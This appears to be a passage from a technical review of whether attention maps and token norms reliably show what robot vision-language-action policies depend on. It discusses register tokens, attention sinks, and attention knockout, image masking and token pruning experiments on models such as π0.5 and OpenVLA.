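More recent experiments on language models also found attention a poor predictor of behaviour. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a model sometimes uses a word after an instruction not to. In cases where the model had a strong tendency to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted into a model's context. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on the model's behaviour. The attention comparison included only 36 matched cases, so it is weak evidence by itself.

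Both experiments averaged attention over the heads. Given the results for AT2, we can't rule out that a few individual heads distinguished the successes from the failures.

### A test on a model that sees images

In *VAttnPO*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They used 200 questions about images and 1,429 of the model's responses. For each question, they gave the model the correct answer and recorded the 20% of image patches it attended to most while processing that answer. They then ranked the words in the model's own reasoning by the share of its attention to the image that fell on these patches just before it produced each word.

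Next, they blocked later tokens from attending to the top 15% of these words and measured how far the log-probability of the model's original answer fell. It fell further than when they blocked the same number of low-ranked words, random words, or words from similar positions in the text. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were large, at 0.96, 1.01 and 0.85. An effect size of 1 means the average difference equals the standard deviation of the differences. The comparison with words from similar positions is the most important, since it makes it unlikely that the top-ranked words mattered only because they came late in the reasoning.

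The type of word could still explain part of the result. The model may attend to the relevant patches just before it writes "cup" or "three", and elsewhere before it writes "the". Blocking "three" would probably affect the answer more than blocking "the", regardless of where the model had been attending. A comparison that also matched nouns with nouns and numbers with numbers would help separate the two effects.

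Zheng and colleagues also found that attention to the image differed more from the pattern recorded with the correct answer in incorrect responses than in correct ones. The gap almost disappeared when they shuffled the patches in the recorded pattern, so it depended on where in the image the model attended. They then used agreement with the recorded pattern to decide which words to reinforce during training, which raised the average score on six image benchmarks from 70.97 to 73.50.

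The attention weights in this model therefore carry some information about its behaviour. But the intervention blocked words in the model's reasoning and didn't remove any image patches, so it doesn't show that the answer depended on the patches with the most attention. Zheng and colleagues treat attention as a useful proxy rather than as evidence of what caused an answer.

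## Why can uninformative image patches have high norms and receive high attention?

In the front view for "pick up the cup", the brightest patch on both maps might be a piece of blank wall, with no stain or shadow that the policy could have learned to rely on. Research on image encoders has found that in some transformers, the tokens at a few blank patches develop very high norms, and other tokens attend to them strongly. This could explain why the patch is bright on both maps, and it has little to do with what the wall looks like.

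### Long vectors on blank patches

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) investigated bright spots in the attention maps of DINOv2, an image encoder trained on images without labels. The spots often lay in plain background areas, and their tokens had unusually high norms (vector lengths). In the largest DINOv2 model, most tokens had norms between 0 and 100, but 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15 of 40, on patches that looked very similar to their neighbours. They appeared only after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

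Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on these tokens to find out what the tokens contained. One model predicted where in the image a token came from, and another reconstructed the pixels of its patch. The researchers also picked one token at random from each image and trained a classifier to identify the image's content from that token alone.

| Test | Ordinary tokens | High-norm tokens |
|---|---|---|
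| Correct position | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Average distance from the correct position | 0.79 | 5.09 |
| Error in the reconstructed pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| Correct ImageNet category | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Correct type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Correct type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The high-norm tokens contained less information about their own patches than other tokens did, and more about the whole image. A token from the blank sky above a car could therefore be more useful for identifying the car than most other tokens. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large encoders learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process global information. Overwriting the token for a patch of sky loses little information if the neighbouring patches look the same.

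If encoders use high-norm patches to store information, giving them extra tokens for storage should make those patches disappear. Darcet and colleagues trained three encoders with extra learnable input tokens, called registers, and discarded the registers' outputs at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared in all three. One register was enough to remove the visible spots from DINOv2's attention maps.

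The registers raised DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet only slightly, from 84.3% to 84.8%. They helped much more when LOST, an algorithm that locates objects using an encoder's features, was applied to DINOv2. LOST's score on one set of photographs rose from 35.3 to 55.4. But its score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1, with OpenCLIP, an encoder that, like SigLIP, learns from images paired with text. This may be because OpenCLIP's value matrices already filter out most of what makes these tokens unusual.

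### Which encoders have them?

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more encoders. They confirmed the main results for the largest DINOv2 model but found that size poorly predicts which other models have the problem. The base version of OpenCLIP had at least as many high-norm tokens as a much larger version, while the small and base versions of DINOv2 had no tokens with unusually high norms. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers* also reports high-norm tokens in DeiT-III Small.

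The finding about global information held up fairly well in encoders of the usual design. In OpenCLIP's base version, a classifier given a single high-norm token identified the ImageNet category of 69% of images, compared with 59% when given an ordinary token. The evidence that high-norm tokens lose position information was weaker. In the same encoder, they gave the correct position slightly more often than ordinary tokens (8.2% against 6.8%), although their average error was larger.

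Two encoders that process images at several resolutions behaved differently. In one of them, PVT, the high-norm tokens predicted their position with 100% accuracy but were worse for classification. So we can't assume that high-norm tokens contain global information in every encoder.

Baxevanakis and colleagues also distinguished high attention from high norms, which Darcet and colleagues had treated as one phenomenon. In DINOv2-Large, the second-largest version of the model, they found a patch that received very high attention but did not have a high norm. An attention map and a norm map of the same image can therefore have different artefacts.

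### Moving a bright spot

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high-norm vectors in OpenCLIP to the feed-forward network in layer 6. Fewer than ten of its neurons consistently had high activations at the patches with these vectors. The class token's attention to individual patches rose sharply just after this layer.

To test whether such neurons caused the long vectors, Jiang and colleagues changed their activations while the encoder ran:

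1. Find the neurons with the highest average activation at high-norm patches, which they call register neurons.
2. For each of these neurons, find its highest activation anywhere in the image.
3. Copy this activation to a patch of their choice and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The long vector and the class token's attention both moved to the chosen patch. The bright spots could even be arranged in a heart shape. The same procedure with random neurons had little effect. These results are strong evidence that a patch can become bright on both maps regardless of what it shows.

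Jiang and colleagues then moved the high-norm vectors out of the image into an extra token initialized to zero. This test-time register needs no retraining. It raised DINOv2's LOST score from 32.2 to 53.8, close to the 56.2 of a version trained with registers.

The encoder still needed the activations somewhere. When Jiang and colleagues set the register neurons to zero without moving their activations elsewhere, OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 20%. So the token for a patch of blank wall can be important to the encoder even though the wall's pixels are not. A saliency map doesn't show this difference because it draws the token's score over the pixels.

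A long vector can also erase what its patch shows. In a test by Jiang and colleagues, photographs of objects with misleading words written on them fooled an image classifier 50.5% of the time. Moving the long vectors onto the words reduced this to 7.5%. If a long vector formed on the cup in a robot's camera image, the policy might lose information about the cup even though the map highlighted it, as an engineer would hope.

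### Attention weights have to go somewhere

As Jiang and colleagues recount, Xiao and colleagues found that language models also give excessive attention to certain high-norm tokens, and named these tokens attention sinks. The sink is often the start token (BOS), which marks the beginning of a text and has no content of its own. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gu and colleagues found that the first token received over 30% of the attention on average in more than 90% of heads in several language models.

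The usual explanation starts from softmax, which forces the weights in each row to add up to 1. A head can't turn itself off by giving every token a low score. If c is any number added to all the scores s, the weights stay the same:

e^(s_j + c) / Σ_k e^(s_k + c) = e^(s_j) / Σ_k e^(s_k)

Suppose a head gives high scores to handles, but the image has none. The gripper, cup and wall all get a score of −5, so each receives a third of the attention, and the head still adds the average of their values to the token.

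A sink solves this. If there is also a start token with a score of 0, it receives 98% of the attention and the other three tokens receive less than 1% each. If the start token's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing. When a cup with a handle appears and its score rises to 5, the cup gets 99% of the attention and the start token gets almost none.

In a model that takes images, the attention sink can also be an image token. *See What You Are Told* (2025) calls this a visual attention sink in large multimodal models. Such a sink would appear as a bright patch on a saliency map, whereas a start token would not appear because it doesn't correspond to any part of the image.

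The same bright spot could be a sink or a register. If the token is a sink with a short value vector, attending to it has very little effect. If it is a register that stores global information, a token that attends to it may be collecting information about the whole scene, including the cup. The attention weight is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires examining the value vector or changing it.

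### Why long vectors attract attention

Long token vectors receive more attention even though normalisation removes their length before the network computes their keys. Normalisation keeps each vector's direction, which a few huge entries can determine almost completely.

Suppose every entry of an ordinary token has size 0.65. With 1,152 entries, its length is about 22. A second token is the same except for one entry of 312, which makes it 313 long. After RMSNorm, the entries of the ordinary token have size 1. In the second token, the huge entry becomes 33.9 and all the others shrink to 0.07. Its key is then approximately

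k ≈ 33.9 w

where w is the column of the key matrix that belongs to the huge entry (leaving out the normalisation's learned gain). Whatever the patch shows has almost no influence on this key. All tokens with the same huge entry have nearly the same key, and any query that points in the direction of w will give them a high score. Training can therefore turn them into a dependable place for attention to go.

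Two findings fit this account. Jiang and colleagues found that register neurons write unusually large values to the same few entries of a token's vector. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2025) compared the outlier tokens that SigLIP-B/16, a smaller SigLIP than the one in π0.5, produced for 64 photographs. The outlier tokens had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, while ordinary tokens had 0.26.

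If the outliers are so similar, it's harder to see how they could identify a particular car. But two vectors with a similarity of 0.89 could share one long component and each have a separate component about a third as long, which might contain the information about the image. Kim and colleagues also measured activations inside the feed-forward networks, so their results don't directly describe the encoder's output tokens.

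When Kim and colleagues blacked out the background of photographs, the outliers emerged in earlier layers and were larger. Removing the object instead changed little. This suggests that the encoder first has to identify patches without useful content, which is easier when they are blank. The plain walls of a robot simulator might therefore produce outliers especially easily, although the experiment used only photographs.

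### Measurements in robot policies

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, encountered this problem in a policy based on π0.5. They mapped the action tokens' attention to understand why the robot failed, but the maps for all three cameras highlighted the same few cells regardless of what was in view. The 12 brightest cells received 31.9% of all attention to the images, although they make up less than 5% of a 16 × 16 grid.

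They traced the bright cells to SigLIP's position embeddings. The encoder adds these learned vectors to the patches before its first layer to mark each patch's place in the grid, and they are the same for every image. Their average length was 22, but one had a length of 313, mostly because of a single entry. The cell at that position alone received up to 29% of the attention to the right wrist camera.

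Larchenko and colleagues added eight registers per camera to SigLIP, along with extra tokens in the language model and the action expert. They also gave each attention head a learned sink, which changes the softmax to

α_j = e^(s_j) / (e^b + Σ_k e^(s_k))

where b is a learned number. The weights on the real tokens can now add up to less than 1, and the rest goes to the sink.

These additions alone didn't solve the problem, as the outlier cells were unchanged early in training. Larchenko and colleagues then copied the position embeddings of the hottest cells into the registers and replaced each original embedding with the average of its neighbours. The training loss rose briefly and recovered within a few hundred steps. Afterwards, the attention maps followed the grippers and the objects.

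This is nearly a direct test of whether such tokens make a policy's attention map highlight the wrong places. The model already had sinks and registers when the cells were bright, so moving the position embeddings probably dimmed them. But the evidence after the change is mostly visual, and the published maps show the old model turning on a radio and the new one reaching for a bag of popcorn, on different colour scales. Larchenko and colleagues also have no evidence that the change made the robot more successful.

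They identify the bright cells with the artefact that Darcet and colleagues described, but the two differ. In DINOv2, the long vectors emerged in the middle of the network, at positions that depended on the image. Here, the vectors were already unusually long before the first layer, and always in the same cells. Turning the camera could move the DINOv2 artefact along with the wall, but the bright cells here would stay where they were.

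We also don't know whether these tokens were empty. Larchenko and colleagues call them content-free, but they didn't report the lengths of the tokens' value vectors or test what information the tokens contained.

Zheng and colleagues measured both attention and values in the action expert of another π0.5 model, and there the main sink was the start token. It received more attention than all the image tokens together and more than all the words together in 12 of 18 layers. The difference was largest in the second layer:

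| Group | Share of attention | Length of value |
|---|---|---|
| Start token | 78% | 0.73 |
| Words | 11.2% | 6.19 (median) |
| Image | 1.2% | 12.50 (median) |

Multiplying the shares by the lengths gives roughly 0.6 for the start token, 0.7 for the words and 0.15 for the image. The start token's large lead in attention disappears once we account for its short value vector.

An image map for this layer would show only how the image's 1.2% is distributed, and rescaling the map would hide how small that share is.

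The results of Larchenko and colleagues may also not fully apply to an ordinary π0.5, which has a start token. Their policy uses learned task embeddings instead of a written instruction, and they list no start token among its inputs. Its image tokens may have received surplus attention that would go to the start token in an ordinary π0.5.

High attention alone doesn't make a token a sink in the original sense. *VLA Knows Its Limits* (2026) calls the first and last action tokens in a chunk "radial action sinks" because they receive extra attention. Zheng and colleagues found that these tokens together received 5.4% of the attention among the 50 action tokens, compared with 4% if it were spread evenly. The two tokens' value vectors had about the same norm as those of the other action tokens, and the extra attention came from the model's position encoding.

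Another policy, *RetoVLA* (2025), passes register tokens to the part that produces actions. With the registers available, attention to blank tables and walls fell, while attention to grippers and target objects rose. This suggests that some of the attention to the background had served the same purpose as the registers.

Evidence about related encoders is less direct. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports substantially more severe outlier tokens in SigLIP 2 than in DINOv2, but π0.5 uses the original SigLIP. Since Larchenko and colleagues attribute the unusual position embeddings to SigLIP's original training, PaliGemma and other versions of π0.5 probably have them too, unless later training changed them. Anyone with a copy of the model could check by computing the norms of its 256 position embeddings. OpenVLA combines features from SigLIP and DINOv2, and DINOv2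 is available with and without registers, so OpenVLA's maps may depend on which version of DINOv2 it uses.

Outlier tokens may explain the background-heavy maps of Zhang and colleagues, but this has not been established. The unusual position embeddings enter SigLIP at its input, so they could affect both of its maps. The longest of these embeddings belongs to a cell at or next to the edge of the grid, where a camera often captures background. But Larchenko and colleagues mapped attention from the action tokens and did not report the lengths of SigLIP's output tokens.

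### When both maps highlight the same wall

A single huge entry in a token's vector can increase the vector's norm and also give the token a key that attracts attention. So if the attention map and the norm map both highlight the wall, they may not be two independent pieces of evidence that the policy relies on it.

Suppose the attention map and the norm map each wrongly highlight the wall in 30% of images. If the errors were independent, both maps would be wrong in 9% of images. If the same tokens always caused both errors, both would be wrong in 30%, and checking the second map would add nothing.

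An artefact in the image encoder can spread to an attention map from a much later part of the model. Jiang and colleagues show this with a few example images in LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Patches with long vectors in the encoder also appeared as bright spots in the language model's attention, averaged over all layers and heads. Adding one test-time register to the encoder removed both artefacts, and the model's average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2.

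The norm map also depends on where the engineer measures the norm. Before SigLIP's final normalisation, a token with a huge entry has a much larger norm than the others. Afterwards, its norm depends mainly on the learned gain for that entry. In the earlier example, with a gain of 1 everywhere else and no bias, the ordinary token would have a norm of about 34. The outlier's norm would be 68 if its huge entry had a gain of 2, 34 if the gain were 1, and 4 if it were 0.1. The same outlier could look bright, normal or dark on the norm map, so disagreement between the two maps doesn't rule out a shared artefact either.

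Outliers in fixed positions could also explain why the norm maps of Zhang and colleagues stayed so stable when they added noise to the background. A bright spot that comes from a position embedding would hardly respond to the noise or to other changes in the image. This also fits the norm's weak correlation with changes in the robot's commands. However, a nearly flat norm map could produce the same results.

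ISS avoids this error because it doesn't use token norms or attention weights. If a cell is bright only because of its position embedding, blurring the wall there should have little effect on the commands. But blurring also makes patches look more like their neighbours, and in encoders such as DINOv2, these patches tend to produce high-norm tokens. A mask could therefore create or move an outlier, and some of the resulting change in the commands would come from the blur itself.

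## What happens when the attended parts of a robot policy are removed or altered?

Researchers have tested robot policies by blocking attention, painting over parts of the camera image and deleting image tokens. Shi and colleagues ran the widest range of tests, mainly on π0.5 and OpenVLA, using LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm moves household objects. LIBERO has several suites of ten tasks. LIBERO-Spatial varies where the objects are, LIBERO-Object varies which object the robot must move, and LIBERO-10 contains longer tasks such as "turn on the stove and put the moka pot on it". In LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their layout stay fixed and only the goal changes (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging the Semantic-Action Gap in Visual Token Pruning for Efficient VLA Inference*).

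### Where the most attended patch lies

Before blocking anything, Shi and colleagues recorded how strongly the action tokens attended to each image patch during LIBERO-10 trials. They used the simulator to identify the patches that showed the robot or a task object.

| Measure | OpenVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most attended patch lies on robot or object | 96% | 63% |
| Share of image attention on robot or object | 59% | 63% |
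| Overlap between the top 10% of patches and robot or object | 0.20 | 0.22 |

The overlap is the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either. If the robot and objects fill a fraction f of the image, a random tenth of the patches would have an overlap of about

0.1f / (0.1 + 0.9f)

This is at most 0.1, even if f is 1. Both policies reached about twice that, so their attention favoured the robot and the objects by more than chance.

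The most attended patch in π0.5 was on the background in more than a third of cases. Fixed bright cells, like those Larchenko and colleagues found in a related policy, could explain some of these misses. In the stove task, attention also shifted from the stove to the moka pot between the first and second halves of the trial, although it may simply have been following the gripper.

All three measures describe only how a policy distributes the attention it gives to the image, so OpenVLA may not rely more on the robot and the objects than π0.5 does, even though its most attended patch suggests so. Suppose an action token in one policy gives 1% of its attention to the cup, 0.5% to the wall and the rest to words, while an action token in another policy gives 40% to the cup, 50% to the wall and 10% to words. Within the image, only the first policy's attention peaks on the cup, but the second policy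 gives the cup forty times as much attention. Attention shares also don't show how much the robot's movement would change if the cup were removed.

### Blocking attention to the image or the text

To measure this dependence, Shi and colleagues used attention knockout, which blocks attention from one group of tokens to another. They added a large negative number to the blocked scores before the softmax, so the blocked weights became zero and the remaining weights grew to add up to 1. The table gives success rates in percent when they did this in every layer, with 200 trials per suite.

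| Policy and blocked attention | LIBERO-10 | Goal | Spatial | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, nothing blocked | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5, from action to image | 0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5, from action to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, between image and text | 0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, between image and text, and from action to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
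| OpenVLA, from action to image | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA, from action to text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When action tokens could not attend to the image, π0.5 almost never succeeded, while OpenVLA still succeeded in 44% of trials on LIBERO-Spatial and 32.5% on LIBERO-Object. OpenVLA therefore depended less on direct access to the image, even though its attention peaked more reliably on the robot and objects. On LIBERO-10, where Shi and colleagues measured the peaks, both policies almost always failed without that access, so the gap in their peak rates (96% versus 63%) doesn't correspond to a difference in dependence there either.

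### Detours through other tokens

OpenVLA can succeed without direct access to the image because the prompt comes after the image in its input. While the model processes its context, before it generates any action, the prompt tokens attend to the image tokens and take up information from them. An action token can then receive this information from the prompt:

image → prompt → action

When Shi and colleagues blocked access to the image during context processing, OpenVLA's success rate fell to zero on all four suites. The model needs the image, but some of the visual information it uses reaches the action indirectly, through the words. A map of attention from the action to the image doesn't show that information.

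Because of the detour, blocking the prompt removes the image information stored in its tokens as well as the instruction. OpenVLA's success rate of zero therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on the words themselves.

In π0.5, the action expert seems to learn the goal mainly from image tokens that already carry information from the instruction. When Shi and colleagues blocked attention from the action tokens to the text, the policy still succeeded in 96.5% of trials on LIBERO-Goal. But success fell to 11.5% when they blocked attention between the image and the text, even though the action tokens could still attend to the instruction directly. A policy that didn't know which of the ten goals to pursue would be right about 10% of the time.

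π0.5's collapse without the image tokens overstates how much the policy depends on the pixels alone. When the action expert reads these tokens, they contain the instruction as well as the camera image, so blocking them removes both.

On LIBERO-10, blocking more attention sometimes reduced success less. Success fell to zero when image and text tokens could not attend to each other, but was 71.5% when the action tokens also could not attend to the text. Without attention to the image, the text tokens may have differed so much from those in training that they caused the action expert to produce the wrong actions. A collapse in success after attention is blocked therefore doesn't always mean that the policy lost information it needed.

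The 71.5% also suggests that the policy can identify the task from many LIBERO-10 scenes alone, since little or none of the instruction could affect the action. Shi and colleagues found further signs of this when they changed an object named in the instruction. Replacing "tomato sauce" with "ketchup" raised success from 55% to 60%, while replacing "moka pot" with "frypan" lowered it from 75% to 30%. If the simulator still checked the original goal, the policy often carried out the original task despite the new wording.

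### Much attention, little dependence

π0.5's text consists of the instruction, a start token and a newline token, and Shi and colleagues also blocked these separately. Removing the action's access to the start and newline tokens lowered average success by 8.5 points, almost entirely because of LIBERO-10. Removing access to the instruction lowered it by 1.3 points, and removing access to the image by 95.9.

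Yet the start token received more attention than the whole image in most layers of the π0.5 model that Zheng and colleagues examined. The two models were trained differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But if attention was similar in both, the total attention a group of tokens receives is a very poor guide to how much the policy depends on those tokens.

The effect of a knockout also depends on the layer. Shi and colleagues repeated the knockouts on single layers and on windows of up to seven layers. Blocking the image only around π0.5's most vulnerable layer reduced success on LIBERO-10 to 4%. OpenVLA had wider vulnerable regions. The layers that matter most in π0.5 may therefore contribute only a small share of a map that averages attention over all its layers.

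### Painting over the cup, the gripper and the wall

A knockout inside the network acts on tokens that have already exchanged information. To test the image regions themselves, Shi and colleagues altered the pixels before the policy received them, replacing a region with the background colour, black, or a coarse mosaic. The table gives the drop in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

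| Region and replacement | π0.5 | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target object, background colour | 76 | 48 | 60 |
| Gripper, background colour | 53 | 52 | 3 |
| Gripper, black | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| Whole robot, background colour | 56 | 69 | 18 |
| Whole robot, black | 14 | 66 | 9 |
| Background, black | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| Background, mosaic | 8 | 3 | 5 |

Without any masking, the three policies succeeded in 87%, 70% and 96% of trials. The drops in the two tables are not directly comparable, because π0.5's unaltered success rate on LIBERO-10 was 75% in the masking runs and 93.5% in the separate knockout runs.

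The choice of replacement can matter more than the choice of region. Covering the gripper with the background colour lowered π0.5's performance by 53 points, but painting it black lowered it by only 7. A black gripper keeps its outline, so its position is still visible. This suggests that π0.5 needs the gripper's position much more than its surface detail. An engineer who had tried only black paint might have concluded that the gripper hardly mattered.

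OpenVLA almost never succeeded when Shi and colleagues hid the whole robot, whatever they replaced it with. This fits with its attention, which nearly always peaked on the robot or an object. But OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of the same model, lost only 3 points when the gripper was hidden. Even closely related policies can depend on different parts of the image, so a map that proved faithful for one would need a new test on the other.

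On LIBERO-10, the background received 41% of OpenVLA's image attention and 37% of π0.5's. Replacing the background with a mosaic reduced success from 54% to 48% for OpenVLA and from 75% to 58% for π0.5. Making it black reduced success further, to 26% and 41%. The policies therefore used at least some of what they attended to in the background, perhaps the layout of the scene. But the black background could also have reduced success simply because it was unfamiliar.

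Shi and colleagues chose the regions for all of these masks by what the regions showed, not by an attention map, so we can't tell from these tests whether the most attended patches on the wall mattered more than the other wall patches.

### Keeping only the highest-ranked patches

Token pruning, which speeds up a policy by deleting the image tokens with the lowest scores, comes closer to such a test. If the robot still succeeds with a small fraction of its tokens, the high-scoring tokens that remain probably contain most of what the policy needs.

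Xu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *FastVLA*, compared three such scores by deleting increasing numbers of image tokens from OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO. The first score takes its queries from the instruction and the rest of the prompt, the second from all tokens, and the third from the image tokens only. With the first score, the success rate stayed close to normal until half of the image tokens were gone. With the other two, it fell much faster and was close to zero when 90% were gone.

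They repeated the comparison on CogACT in SIMPLER, a simulator built to resemble real robot scenes. The table gives the average success rate over two tasks, each in two visual settings. Without pruning, CogACT succeeded in 87% of these trials.

| Queries | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted | 90% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens | 87% | 82% | 64% | 38% |
| All tokens | 86% | 79% | 62% | 39% |
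| Image tokens | 84% | 74% | 51% | 8% |

The first two scores were nearly tied on CogACT, so the prompt's large advantage over all tokens didn't carry over, but the third score was weak again. That weakness is relevant to Zhang and colleagues' attention baseline, which also sums attention between image patches. A wall patch resembles many other wall patches, so a score based on similarity between patches will tend to rank it highly. Pruning by that score could keep many redundant wall patches and remove the ones that show the cup.

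However, Xu and colleagues computed their scores from the tokens at the language model's input, not from the model's own attention weights. They normalised the tokens, took dot products between them, and applied a softmax. This skips the learned query and key matrices, so the scores measure how similar the tokens are before the first layer. The experiment therefore suggests that the choice of queries matters, but it doesn't directly test the attention in SigLIP or in any later layer. Deleting patches in random order would also have been a useful control, since the 8% result might be no better than chance.

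They also used the spread of the scores to decide how many tokens to keep at each step. Their measure is

K_eff = 1 / Σ_j q_j²

where the q_j are the highest scores, rescaled to add up to 1. Four equal scores give a K_eff of 4, and scores of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.06. When K_eff was low compared with the previous ten steps, they deleted more tokens. This raised average success with OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO to 96.5%, compared with 95.3% for a fixed number of tokens with the same total budget. The spread of such a map therefore seems to contain some information about how much of the image a step requires.

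### Attention before and during the action

The prompt can only indicate which parts of the image are relevant to the task as a whole, and moving the gripper the last few centimetres may require other patches. Liu and colleagues compared the patches that received the most attention while OpenVLA processed its context with those that received the most while it generated the action. On average about half were the same, and in individual trials the overlap often fell below 30%.

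The meaning of these numbers depends on how many patches each set contains. On average, two random selections of half the image would share 50% of their patches, and two random selections of an eighth would share 12.5%. Liu and colleagues show sets of several sizes but give the average overlap as a single approximate figure. Token order may also have lowered the overlap, because attention among OpenVLA's image tokens is skewed towards patches near the start of the sequence, while action tokens can attend to every patch.

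Their pruning method, VLA-Pruner, uses attention from both stages:

1. Select the image tokens with the most attention during context processing.
2. Select equally many by the attention that action tokens gave them in the previous three control steps, with more weight on recent steps. The current action's attention isn't available yet, because the model hasn't generated the action.
3. Combine the two selections.
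4. Keep the tokens that differ most from one another until the set is small enough.

They compared it with methods that use only one of these ingredients. FastV ranks tokens by attention during context processing, and SparseVLM ranks them by attention from the text. DivPrune ignores attention and keeps tokens that are as different from each other as possible. The table gives OpenVLA's average success rate on LIBERO, which was 76% without pruning.

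| Method | 50% kept | 25% kept | 12.5% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastV | 74% | 67% | 49% |
| SparseVLM | 72% | 67% | 49% |
| DivPrune | 70% | 61% | 45% |
| VLA-Pruner | 77% | 75% | 68% |

When only 32 of 256 tokens were kept, ranking tokens by attention during context processing was just 4 points better than ignoring attention. It was slightly worse than ignoring attention on OpenVLA-OFT (52% compared with 55%) and π0 (53% compared with 55%). Ranking by attention from the text did better on both models, at 60% and 58%. This agrees with the tests by Xu and colleagues, but the margin is much smaller than the one they found on OpenVLA-OFT.

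With VLA-Pruner, π0 kept 83% success on the same small share of tokens, compared with 94% unpruned. Attention from the action probably explains part of this result, but the method also removes near-duplicates, which FastV and SparseVLM don't. In a separate comparison, Liu and colleagues found that the full method did better than attention from either stage alone. So even the action's attention from recent steps misses some tokens the policy needs.

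### Deleting the attended background

Pruning methods designed for speed delete tokens with low scores. DTP, the method of Li and colleagues, instead deletes some tokens with high attention. It first marks the image region most relevant to the prompt. It then deletes any token outside this region that receives more attention from the action than a set multiple of the highest attention inside the region. If attention reflects what a policy needs, deleting these tokens should do more harm than deleting others nearby.

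Li and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a simulated WidowX arm. Their controls deleted random tokens, either anywhere or only outside the marked region.

| Version | SpatialVLA | Nora | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 29.2% | 6.2% | 68.7% |
| DTP | 37.5% | 11.5% | 74.0% |
| Random tokens outside the region | 17.7% | 5.2% | 62.5% |
| Random tokens anywhere | 15.6% | 3.1% | 53.1% |
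| DTP without smoothing or corner suppression | 29.2% | 4.2% | 67.7% |

Removing the highly attended tokens outside the region improved all three policies, while removing random ones made them worse. But the gains were small in absolute terms. Nearly all the results for individual tasks are multiples of 1/24, which suggests 24 trials per task and 96 per policy. If so, DTP added eight successes for SpatialVLA and five each for Nora and UniVLA, and chance could account for any one of these differences. On another simulated robot, SpatialVLA and Nora gained about 1 to 2.5 points.

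The last row shows that the gains vanished when Li and colleagues left out the steps that smooth the relevance map and darken its corners. Without those steps, SpatialVLA's results matched the unpruned policy's exactly on every task, so this version may have deleted very little. The improvement seems to depend at least as much on favouring the centre of the image as on attention.

If the gains are real, the deleted tokens must have been influencing the movement, since deleting them would otherwise not have improved success. The highly attended background may have strongly affected these policies and made them perform worse. The attention map would then be faithful even though the policy was faulty. Success rates alone can't distinguish a token that the policy ignores from one that helps in some trials and harms in others.

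Li and colleagues also found that, in all three policies, failed trials had more attention outside the marked region than successful ones, especially in the middle of a trial. As with the nuisance ratio, this background attention could be a result of the failures rather than their cause.

### Redundant patches

Pruning results are easy to overinterpret, because a policy can do without a patch that it relies on. Suppose two neighbouring patches both show the handle of a cup, and the policy can locate the handle from either one:

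- With both patches, the robot grasps the cup.
- With only the left patch, it still grasps the cup.
- With only the right patch, it still grasps the cup.
- With neither, it misses.

If two patches give a policy the same information, deleting one at a time would make both look unimportant. This kind of test can miss shortcuts for the same reason. If a policy can find the cup either by its shape or by a stain on the wall, deleting the stain's token in a familiar scene changes nothing. The robot might still follow the stain in a new room where the stain and the cup's shape indicate different locations.

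Image tokens are highly redundant. Xu and colleagues cite a published result for another pruning method, SpecPrune-VLA, which achieved 96.1% success on LIBERO with OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 97.0% for the unpruned model, while using 43% of the language model's usual computation. This doesn't show that the deleted patches never influenced the robot.

A token may also have passed its information to other tokens before it is deleted. VLA-Pruner deletes tokens at the third layer of the language model, so a deleted cup patch can still affect the robot's movement through neighbouring tokens. Painting over the cup in the image prevents this, but it gives the policy an unfamiliar image.

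Success is also a coarse measure of a deletion's effect. A robot that receives a new image every fraction of a second can correct a slightly wrong movement at the next step, so a deletion may change every command without causing a failure. A measure based on the commands, like the one in ISS, would capture that change.

### The same map, a different movement

*STAR* (2026) changes a policy's hidden states and behaviour while the attention maps stay nearly the same.

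This is possible because the map shows the attention weights but not the values they multiply. Suppose an action token gives the cup a weight of 0.6 and the wall a weight of 0.4, and the wall's value is zero. If the cup's value changes from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the token receives (−0.6, 0) instead of (0.6, 0). This could reverse the direction of the movement, but the cup would be as bright on the map as before.

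The LIBERO-Goal knockout could have had a similar effect on π0.5. It blocked attention between the image and the text, so the action tokens could still attend to every patch, but the patches no longer carried information about which goal to pursue. An action map that still highlighted the gripper and the objects would have looked normal while the robot carried out the wrong task.

### Which attention tracks dependence?

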